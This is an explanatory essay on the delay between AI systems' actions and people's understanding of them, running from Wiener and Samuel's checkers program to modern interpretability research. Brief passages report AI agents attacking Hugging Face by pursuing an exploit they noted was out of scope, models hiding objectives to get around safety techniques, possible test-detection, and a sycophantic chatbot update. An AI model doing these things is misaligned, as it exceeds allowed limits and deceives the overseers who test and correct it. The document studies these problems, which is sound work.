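# The delay between what learning machines do and what people understand of it

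## Wiener's 1960 warning and what it means to understand in time

Most present-day artificial intelligence systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. The people who build such a system know how they trained it, but they often do not know how it arrives at a particular answer or action, and they may work that out only afterwards, if at all. The understanding delay is the time between a machine's action and the moment when people can explain how it came about. How much the delay matters depends on what the machine can do in the meantime. Some researchers think the delay persists and will grow, some hope to understand a network in full before its release, and others think partial understanding is enough if people also test the system and investigate what goes wrong.

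Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, raised this worry before today's learning machines existed, in a Chicago lecture in December 1959. *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He thought this could make them dangerous as well as effective. He entirely rejected the opinion that nothing can come out of a machine which nobody put into it. That opinion was comfortable because people could interfere at any time with a machine that had no originality.

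### Wiener's argument

Wiener conceded that people may, in principle, be able to comprehend the behaviour of any machine they can build "sooner or later". But comprehension may take longer than the machine takes to do its work, and he set no upper limit on the time, which might be years or generations. This could happen even if the machine were no more intelligent than its makers. Over a limited range, machines already worked faster and more precisely than people, so people might understand how a machine had performed a task only long after the task was over. They could still criticise the machine, but to no effect. Wiener concluded that, to ward off disaster, human understanding should in general develop *pari passu* with the machine's performance, that is, at an equal pace.

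Wiener's working example was a checkers (draughts) program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. The simplest game-playing machine scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and mobility, each with a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest total. Opponents soon find such a player rigid. A learning machine from time to time reviews the recorded games and calculates which weighting would have best fitted the won games. In *God and Golem, Inc*, which he finished in 1963, Wiener suggested that command of the board, mobility and number of pieces might then count in the ratio 10:3:2 instead of 9:4:4. According to the 1960 article, the program could beat the man who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of this. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, had reported 8 or 10 hours.

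Wiener took this to mean that such machines escape "from the completely effective control" of their maker. That is too strong, because Samuel still controlled the computer when he lost games to his program, and he noted in his paper that an operator could return the program to an earlier state by hand if the learning went wrong. The defeats do suggest that the program behaved in ways Samuel had not foreseen, which is enough to support the argument about delay.

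The other examples in the article show different ways of being late, although Wiener doesn't distinguish between them. A driver may see a wall but hit it before he can stop, because human senses and muscles are slow. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand, because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. Wiener considers people who have a working off-switch but no information about when to use it to be in the same condition. The sorcerer's apprentice, who has set a broom to carrying water, knows that something is wrong but lacks the charm that stops it, and might drown while looking it up in his master's books. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity presumably understands how it makes bottles, but he goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier.

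Wiener had only a fallback for machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to intervene. He wrote that people had better be quite sure the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that the intentions a machine seems to show are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who believed otherwise had to believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion.

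As a statement about causes this is hard to fault. Samuel wrote the procedure that adjusted the weights, and every weight followed from that procedure and the games played. Wiener later granted the point "in one sense". The designer may have built in all the machine's unexpected intelligence, he wrote, without having foreseen each new habit. If Samuel had foreseen them, he should have had no difficulty in winning, whereas for a considerable period the program beat him rather consistently. (Wiener was fair enough to add that Samuel was no checkers expert, and that with some further instruction and practice he won again.)

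Losing to a machine does not necessarily mean failing to understand it. A pocket calculator beats its designer at multiplication, yet people understand how it works. Samuel's program looked at least three moves ahead, and as many as 20 along some lines, so a person could understand the search perfectly and still lose because the program searched faster.

Better evidence comes from Samuel's own account of the experiments. The program judged a position by a weighted sum of terms, each measuring some property of the board. Samuel supplied a list of 38 terms, plus a fixed one for the number of pieces. The program used 16 of the 38 at a time, decided which to drop, and set the size and sign of their weights. During a first series of 28 games, the ranking of the terms by weight kept changing. At least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two returned to the top with their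 signs reversed, so that what had counted in favour of a position now counted against it. Samuel called the learning "quite erratic and none too stable", and after the series he could report only that he had identified some of the more obvious reasons for this instability.

Other limits took far longer to come to light. In *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), a draft epilogue to his checkers papers, Samuel wrote that two basic assumptions behind the earlier work now appeared untenable, and that certain limits of the learning method "only slowly became apparent". This was 21 years after the first paper, though active work on the program had stopped about ten years before the epilogue. Samuel had also come to understand the method's limits, not the reason for any one move. Even so, in the example Wiener had chosen, the person best placed to shorten the understanding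 delay took about two decades to recognize these limits.

Samuel did not think his checkers program vindicated Wiener. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the field as no threat to man. In comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged the fears largely unjustified. He was surely right about checkers, where it did not matter how long the explanation took.

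An argument by Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence at the same institute as Wiener, helps show where the reply goes wrong as an answer to Wiener. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, Minsky (1967) held that the popular belief that computers do only what people program them to do confuses form with content. The programmer has to be exact about the grammar of the programming language but may have only a range of acceptable results in mind. So a machine can follow its instructions to the letter while nobody grasps, in time, what they will lead to. "It did what the program told it to do" is an explanation available at once for every program, and it would not have helped the bottle manufacturer decide when to stop.

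### What people put into a neural network

Samuel knew of another way to make machines learn, which was to induce behaviour in a randomly connected net by reward and punishment. He called this the neural-net approach, and present-day artificial intelligence is based on it. He thought it was a long way from practical use, and chose instead to write a program organised to learn one specific thing.

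A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. The usual teaching example reads handwritten digits. Its input is a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 numbers for brightness. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every one of those numbers by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple fixed function *f*:

output of a unit = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

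For each input, a layer computes a list of numbers called its activation, which becomes the input of the next layer. The last layer has ten units, one for each digit, and the unit with the largest output gives the answer. With two middle layers of 16 units each, the network has 12,960 weights and 42 biases, or 13,002 numbers in all. The weights and biases stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every picture.

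Nobody picks the network's 13,002 weights and biases. 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, a lesson from an animated mathematics site, describes how people show the network many digits with the right labels and the computer adjusts the network. For each picture, the computer squares the difference between each output and the desired output, then adds up the squares. The average of these sums over tens of thousands of pictures is called the cost. The computer uses calculus to find the combination of small changes to all the weights and biases that lowers the cost most efficiently, makes those changes, and repeats the process. People write this procedure, choose the measure of cost and collect the examples, but nothing they write in the program describes what a 7 looks like.

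3Blue1Brown had predicted that the units of the network's second layer would pick out little edges in the picture, and was surprised by the result. After training, the weights looked almost random, with some loose patterns and hardly any of the expected ones. Anyone can print all of the network's weights without knowing what they do together.

The language models behind today's chatbots and software agents learn from text by the same kind of adjustment, applied to billions of weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states that developers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge, and that the result is a web of connections no human can easily decipher. Samuel's reply is harder to defend for these models than for his checkers program, because he chose his 38 terms and knew what each measured, while training a neural network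 produces the terms as well as their weights.

### Four moments and one condition

Wiener's phrase *pari passu* describes two things advancing side by side, but his examples are all about deadlines. This report uses a scheme of four moments, which is not Wiener's own, to make the deadline explicit.

- **A**, the action: the machine does something.
- **D**, detection: people know that it did.
- **E**, explanation: people can say how the action came about.
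- **L**, the last point at which an intervention, begun then, still helps.

The detection delay is D − A and the understanding delay is E − A. Wiener's condition is that E comes before L.

L depends far more on the action than on the machine. For a bad habit in a checkers program, L hardly ever arrives, so a delay of 21 years did Samuel little or no harm. For the car, L comes a moment before it reaches the wall. In the bottle factory, L had passed six months before D. A one-week delay in understanding could be harmless in one use of a system and ruinous in another.

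People can meet the condition by understanding the machine before it acts, so that E precedes A. Someone who knows the mechanism well enough can predict the action and already explain it. Wiener thought this possible for ticktacktoe, where a player can contemplate every possibility in advance. He wrote that no comparably complete theory existed for checkers, chess, war or business.

They can also meet it while the action is under way, with E between A and L. According to Wiener, people usually get what they want this way, by comparing each intermediate result with what they had expected and turning back if it disappoints. If the feedback runs inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached the final goal, catastrophe becomes much more likely. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle for taking over.

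The remaining way is to leave E where it is and move L, by slowing the action down or making it reversible. Samuel could do this with his checkers program by restoring an earlier state of it; whether anyone could or should do the same with commercial systems is a question of policy. This approach still requires some understanding. Wiener accepted "failsafe" devices, which steer a failure into a harmless form, where engineers understand the particular danger they face. He thought them of very little value against a danger that nobody has recognised, and anyone who must decide which of a machine's actions to make reversible faces the same difficulty.

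Preventing harm may not require an explanation. A driver who brakes in time does not need to know why the steering failed; it is enough that D comes before L. Similarly, Wiener's patient with ataxia needs a report on the position of his legs, not a theory of walking. These cases suggest that the condition is stricter than safety requires. But a person can know that a machine acted without being able to tell whether the action was harmful, and stopping one action does not remove whatever disposed the machine to it. Present-day views differ on how often detection alone is enough.

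### That, how and why

"Understanding" in this argument covers several kinds of knowledge, which can arrive years apart. People may know that a machine acted, what process it used, or why its training produced that process. The root cause is the feature of the training or setting that disposed the machine to behave as it did.

Samuel's first 28 games show all of these in a machine simple enough to follow. He could see that the play was erratic, because the program frequently printed its leading terms. Part of the process was that new terms rose to the top of the ranking on too little evidence. The root cause was his own rule, which introduced a new term about once every eight moves. The learning became far more stable when Samuel cut the rate to once every 32 moves, but he made several other changes at the same time, so it is unclear how much the lower rate contributed.

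With a large neural network, each kind of knowledge takes different work to obtain. People monitoring a log of its actions may learn within seconds that something happened. To understand the process behind it, interpretability researchers have to explain the behaviour in terms of the network's internal activations. To find the root cause, they have to examine the training data and procedure, and often train further models to test a suspected cause. Investigators of recent incidents with AI agents have had to treat these as separate inquiries. Wiener's complaint was mainly about process. He wrote that programming of this kind leaves the designer without an effective understanding of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions. Samuel replied with a claim about where a machine's intentions originate, which is closer to a claim about root causes, so the two men were partly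 addressing different questions.

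## The view that the delay persists and is growing

Some of the people who now make Wiener's complaint run companies that build the machines. One is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work. He thought they were right to be concerned, and called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

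Amodei starts from the difference between trained models and programs that people write by hand. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chooses one word over another, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, who says such systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener can choose a plant's species, water it and put up a trellis, but can't predict its exact shape and may have trouble explaining it afterwards. Developers are in a similar position, and they struggle to rule out harmful behaviour without seeing a model's mechanisms.

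In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, similarly calls the present situation an anomaly, because the technology is advancing at a staggering pace and the understanding of it is not. Developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the training in ways they hope will work, and train again. They learn only afterwards what their choice of data did. For example, text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate teaches a model both, and ordinary training offers no way to separate them.

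Amodei and Goodfire both think the delay can be avoided. Amodei describes a "race between interpretability and model intelligence" that people can still win, and Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Their view is best read as a prediction that the delay will persist and grow unless people make a special effort to reduce it. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this view because it develops the remedy it recommends.

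Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, goes further and sides with the pessimists, calling the hope of complete transparency vain. He argues that an explanation, like a map, must leave things out to be useful, so people will only ever have partial interpretations of a neural network. This may well be right, but it doesn't establish a harmful delay, because an explanation can omit nearly everything and still reveal an important error. One of Demichelis's own examples is an image classifier that treats snow as the sign of a wolf, because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. A method that only shows which pixels counted most could expose that mistake.

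### Release need not wait for an explanation

Training produces a model that does something useful, and people can see that by trying it. Explaining how the model does it is separate work, and training doesn't require anyone to do it first. This argument seems right, and it is the main reason to expect the delay to persist.

It is still a fact about companies and laws as much as about neural networks. Amodei notes that the law requires some decisions to be explainable, such as those on mortgages, and that this keeps opaque models out. Developers could also agree to go more slowly. In 2025 Amodei was sceptical of this even among companies in democratic countries, and compared it to trying "to stop a freight train with your toe". By June 2026 Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development so that alignment research could keep up, according to Scientific American's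 *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. (Alignment research tries to make models act as their developers intend.)

Competition tends to lengthen the delay. In the prospectus for its sale of shares, Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best models. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) quotes the company's admission that the models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Companies list possible risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence that it will happen. It does show that Anthropic considers it a real possibility that models will be released before people understand them.

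### More activity than people can read

The case for a growing delay starts with how much work models do. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, and that its engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. If the engineers had spent the same amount of time reading code as before, each line would have received about an eighth as much attention.

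Investigators have already faced this problem. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, another company that hosts AI models, while working on a benchmark. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that there was so much evidence that outside investigators had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

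The arithmetic of a queue shows how the delay could grow even while people get better at explaining. Suppose that *r* behaviours in need of an explanation turn up each month, that people explain *s* of them each month in order of arrival, and that *r* is larger than *s*. A behaviour that turns up at time *t* then has to wait

waiting time = (*r*/*s* − 1) × *t*

If new behaviours appear twice as fast as people can explain them, one that appears after a year is explained a year later. That delay stays the same if both rates double.

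But the figures on code measure volume, and *r* may be far smaller. If a thousand agents break a rule for the same reason, one explanation covers them all, and most working code needs no explanation. People cannot read everything, but the part they don't read may not contain anything they would need explained.

People can also raise *s* by having models do the explaining, but this has its own risk. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that the company says its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

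### New models and old questions

An explanation of one model might not be true of the next. Goodfire warns that what a model's components represent can change even during a single training run, making the tools for interpreting them outdated. If developers replace models faster than researchers can explain them, researchers will always be studying models that have already been replaced.

Developers carry some knowledge over from one model to the next. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic uses experience with earlier models as evidence that its newer ones are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Methods carry over too. Amodei reports that one technique for finding human-readable concepts worked on models of all sizes. Researchers still have to redo the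 catalogue of findings for each model, so this step of the argument is about how much work each model takes.

It is harder to say whether models are becoming more difficult to understand. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that alignment auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, VandeHei and Allen report. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor. These are informed judgements rather than measurements.

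A more hopeful reading is that the field is young. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, objects to calling AI a black box, because anyone who has a model's weights can read its internal state layer by layer. He considers "not fully understood" a very ordinary condition for a field this new, and he dates the field, for language models, to 2017 at the earliest. He compares it to the study of the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s, and they still argue about what it does and why.

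Henry is right that being unable to look at a system is different from being unable to understand it. But the worm is an awkward example for an optimist, because researchers have had a complete diagram of it for four decades and still haven't settled the argument. The worm also stayed the same size during that time, while larger learning machines are released every few months.

### The person asked to step in

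Even if people notice in time that something is wrong, someone may have to take over, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation itself makes this person less able to do so. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants in which a computer ran the process and an operator stood by for abnormal conditions.

Her operator is at a disadvantage in several ways. Physical skill fades without use. A practised operator brings a plant smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while an unpractised one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people build and keep it by acting and seeing what happens. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Operators on manual control might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for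 that in an emergency. A company can't count on the operator to have been watching either, because studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens.

An alarm can monitor the system, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm was not working properly. The same question applies to models that read other models' logs. Her most serious objection was that the operator is given "an impossible task". A company installs the computer because it does the work better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. The operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

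Bainbridge's argument is in one respect stronger for learned systems. The operator in her plants could at least call a more experienced colleague, and the computer followed rules that engineers had specified, whereas no one has comparable knowledge of a large language model. However, learned systems are often easier to stop. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down was simple and cheap, and saw the real difficulty in cases like an aircraft in flight, which somebody has to stabilise. Most coding agents are easier to stop than an aircraft, as long as somebody notices in time. Her argument applies fully only where people come to depend on a learned system that they cannot simply switch off.

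Bainbridge also thought that a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or practice on simulators, could prevent some of the loss of skill. If a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, she wrote, the computer has to decide by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even when this is less efficient. This design rule is close to Wiener's *pari passu* and has the same drawback of slowing down a machine that a company adopts largely for its speed.

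### Medicines and steam engines

The main objection to this view is that people have often used things long before they understood them, and were right to. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't show until 1971 that it works by blocking the body's production of substances called prostaglandins. Hardly anyone would say that people should have waited those 72 years to use it. Regulators still approve medicines whose mechanism nobody knows, based on evidence from trials.

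A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957 and withdrew it in 1961, after doctors had linked it to birth defects. Finding that link was enough to stop the sales, though it came too late to protect more than 10,000 children. Biochemists did not identify the protein through which the drug causes the defects until 2010.

Those who think AI is different reply that the earlier technologies changed slowly and did not choose their own methods. They are only partly right about speed. A released model can be as constant as aspirin if its weights are fixed. New models come out quickly, but drug companies also bring out new compounds every year, and regulators handle this by requiring new trials for each.

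Drug trials, however, work because a pill acts the same way inside a trial as outside it. Henry, who otherwise resists talk of black boxes, concedes that if a model can detect testing and behaves differently in response, no number of passed tests proves anything. That is a little too strong, since the tests would still show some of what the model can do, but they would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

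The point about means is the stronger part of the reply. A boiler may burst, but it won't look for another way to raise the pressure after an engineer has fitted a safety valve. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something similar to looking for another way. One of them noted in its written reasoning that the exploit was outside the intended scope, but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

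Still, horses and sheepdogs also choose how to reach a goal, and people worked with them for thousands of years without neuroscience. Goodfire itself compares present-day training to selective breeding. Instead of a theory, people had long familiarity with animals that changed little from one generation to the next and acted at a pace they could watch. The reply therefore holds best for systems that are replaced quickly and choose how to reach a goal, as today's agents are and do. It holds poorly for systems that are more like aspirin, such as a fixed program that sorts X-rays.

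### What the view predicts

If the view is right, serious incidents should take a long time to explain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has set out what independent researchers would need to do to find a root cause. According to The Decoder, they would need, among other things, to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A more thorough investigation would remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. If investigators established root causes within days and confirmed them with such experiments, that would count against the view.

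If this view is right, models should also keep surprising their developers after release. Counting surprises is a poor test, because more users will find more oddities in any product, and a year with few surprises may mean only that nobody was looking. Developers could instead list, before release, the ways a model might misbehave. If the list included nearly all the serious incidents that followed, that would be stronger evidence against the view.

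The boldest prediction is that better tools will not narrow the gap. Tom's Hardware reported that the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, warned in June 2026 that misalignment could keep "growing more frequent but less understood". To test the prediction, researchers would have to compare the delay for the newest models of each year, so a full account in 2027 of a model from 2019 would not be evidence against it.

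They would also have to check that the explanations are true. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several standard methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. Such a method could make the delay appear to shrink by producing a wrong explanation sooner. If people found true explanations of new models sooner each year, and soon enough to act on them, the delay would not be growing, and the view would lose most of its practical importance.

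## The view that a network can be understood in full before release

Some researchers hope to meet Wiener's condition by fully explaining a trained network before its release. They want to find out what each part does and how the parts work together, then predict the network's behaviour from that, as an engineer predicts a circuit's behaviour from its diagram. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability, and Amodei names Chris Olah as one of the first to attempt it systematically.

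A ChatGPT update in April 2025 made the chatbot flatter its users extravagantly and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the release that something felt off, but the problem became clear only from users' reports. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that better interpretability tools might have let OpenAI trace the testers' impression to a specific change in the model before releasing the update.

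The main reason for optimism is that researchers can read every weight and activation in a network and repeat an experiment as often as they like, changing one number at a time. Biologists can't do this with *C. elegans*, because they can't return a worm to exactly the state it was in a minute ago. Hardly anyone has tried yet: Goodfire guesses in its essay that fewer than 150 people worked on interpretability full time. None of this shows that a full explanation of a network would be simple enough for people to understand, and Goodfire concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will ever be able to explain.

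Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, divide the work into four steps: split the network into components, describe each one, work out how they interact to produce behaviour, and check the result. The first step already poses problems. Lee Sharkey and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* that networks do not naturally divide along the lines of their architecture, and that current ways of dividing them lack solid theoretical foundations.

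### A network that adds by turning a circle

Researchers have come close to completing all of these steps for a tiny network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. A clock does the same with 12: five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a single layer and (going by its dimensions) roughly 227,000 weights and biases. Its inputs were two numbers from 0 to 112, which it received as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. It gave each of the 113 possible answers a score, and the highest-scoring one was taken as its answer.

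There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got all the training questions right but did badly on the rest, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it rather suddenly began to get the other questions right. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

By then the network had turned addition into rotation. Imagine a circle with 113 evenly spaced marks. At frequency *k*, each number *a* sits *k* × *a* marks round the circle, at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network represents this position by two numbers, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). It then combines the positions of *a* and *b* using two identities from school trigonometry:

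cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The result is the position of the sum. A full turn leads back to the start of the circle, so there is no need to subtract 113 separately. Finally, the network compares this position with that of each candidate answer *c*, and adds up the comparisons over all the frequencies it uses:

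score(*c*) = sum over *k* of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

A cosine is never more than 1, and here it equals 1 only when *c* is the right answer.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 50 + 80, the correct answer is 17, the remainder when 130 is divided by 113. At frequency 14, the number 50 is 700 marks round a circle of 113 marks, which is six full turns and 22 marks, or 70.1°. The number 80 is at 1,120 marks, which is nine turns and 103 marks, or 328.1°. The cosine and sine are 0.341 and 0.940 for 50, and 0.849 and −0.528 for 80. The identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b gives 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 = 0.786, the cosine of 38.2°, which is 12 marks round the circle. The number 17 is at the same place, since 14 × 17 = 238, or two turns and 12 marks.

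One frequency would not be enough to pick out 17 clearly. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, hardly less than the right one. The other frequencies separate them:

| Candidate *c* | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
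| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

These sums weight every frequency equally, while the real network weights some more than others. With equal weights, no wrong answer scores higher than 33 does.

Nanda and colleagues checked the explanation against the network. Cosines at the five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing everything else from the scores cut its measured error by 70%, so the unexplained remainder was mostly noise. When the researchers instead removed the ten directions in the activations that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same score. Explanations of networks are rarely much better than this one.

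By following the five frequencies through training, the researchers could also see the circular method begin to form after about 1,400 passes and continue until about 9,400, while results on new questions stayed poor. Those results improved sharply only afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. This is encouraging for the view, because it shows that people can find a mechanism before it affects behaviour. But the researchers knew which frequencies to follow only because they had already analysed the finished network, and they still could not predict when the improvement would come.

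The analysis took a lot of manual work on a single, very regular task, and a commercial model would be far harder to explain. The network also has only 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone could find out all its answers by testing every input, without a full explanation. Such an explanation would matter most for models with far too many possible inputs to test.

Even closely related problems proved hard to understand. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms for the same addition task. Networks that multiply modulo a prime remained poorly understood for longer. Researchers had found all frequencies mixed together in them, which suggested a less interpretable method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the mixture came from using mathematics suited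 to addition. The right analysis shows that the network converts multiplication into addition by writing each number as a power of a fixed one. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. Finding the right analysis of this toy problem took more than three years after the addition result, although an optimist can point out that the mechanism was tidy all along.

### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

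In larger networks, researchers first tried interpreting individual units, called neurons. This sometimes worked with image models. Amodei describes a car-detecting neuron that drew on wheel detectors active below the car. But other neurons responded to things with no obvious connection. One responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When Anthropic turned to language models in 2021, its researchers found that the vast majority of neurons mixed many words and concepts.

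The leading explanation for why single neurons are hard to read has been the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it cannot give each concept its own neuron. Instead, it represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular combination of activity across many neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, now argue that single neurons are easier to read than the hypothesis suggests.

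Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Their activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point on a plane, with three concepts represented by three directions 120° apart. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The network can recover the right concept by setting negative values to zero. But if the first two concepts are both present at strength 1, they partly cancel, and each measures only 0.5. Superposition therefore works well only if few concepts are present at once. This is plausible for text, since a sentence about tax law is rarely also about whales.

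The concepts would be perfectly separate, but along directions nobody had thought to measure. Anyone looking at one of these two neurons would find it active for more than one concept and might conclude that the network was disorganized.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on activations recorded from the first. It has a large dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂, … *d*ₙ, each of length 1 and usually many more in number than the neurons. It rewrites every activation *x* as an approximate sum of a few of them:

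*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ + *b*

Each strength *f* is zero or positive, and *b* is a fixed offset. In the standard form, training adjusts the dictionary and the rule for choosing strengths so as to minimise

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is large if the sum is a poor copy of the activation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the autoencoder from using many directions at once. Researchers choose λ to set the balance between them.

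Suppose that two neurons have activations of 3 and 4. The autoencoder could describe this as 3 of the first neuron and 4 of the second, for a penalty of 7λ. If its dictionary also contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can describe the same activation as 5 of that direction, which reduces the penalty to 5λ. Training therefore favours directions that capture common combinations of activations. Researchers hope that these directions are the concepts the network works with, but the loss has no term for concepts or for what the network does next with the activation. The penalty also makes the measured strength slightly too low. In this example, the loss is lowest at a strength of 5 − λ/2 rather than 5.

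Researchers call a direction in the dictionary a feature when it stands for something a person can name. To name it, they collect the passages in which the feature is most active and look for what these have in common, or have a language model do it. Amodei's examples include "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating" and "genres of music that express discontent". Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them.

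Researchers can also use features to change a model's behavior. Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. This result is hard to explain if the feature is only a pattern in the data, though it provides little evidence about the millions of features that nobody has tested this way.

A larger dictionary can split a behavior across more specific features. Using a related kind of dictionary, Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts, and features tended to become more specific as the dictionary grew. Someone who wants to know when the model will produce "during" has to gather the relevant features by hand.

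### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't explain how a network works. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that traces how features influence one another on the way to a particular output and records this in an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

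A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its layers of neurons process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model that keeps the attention layers but uses features in place of the neurons. They get these features by training a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each feature reads the activation at one layer and helps reproduce the output of the neurons at that layer and later ones. The loss is again a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, though this penalty levels off for strong features.

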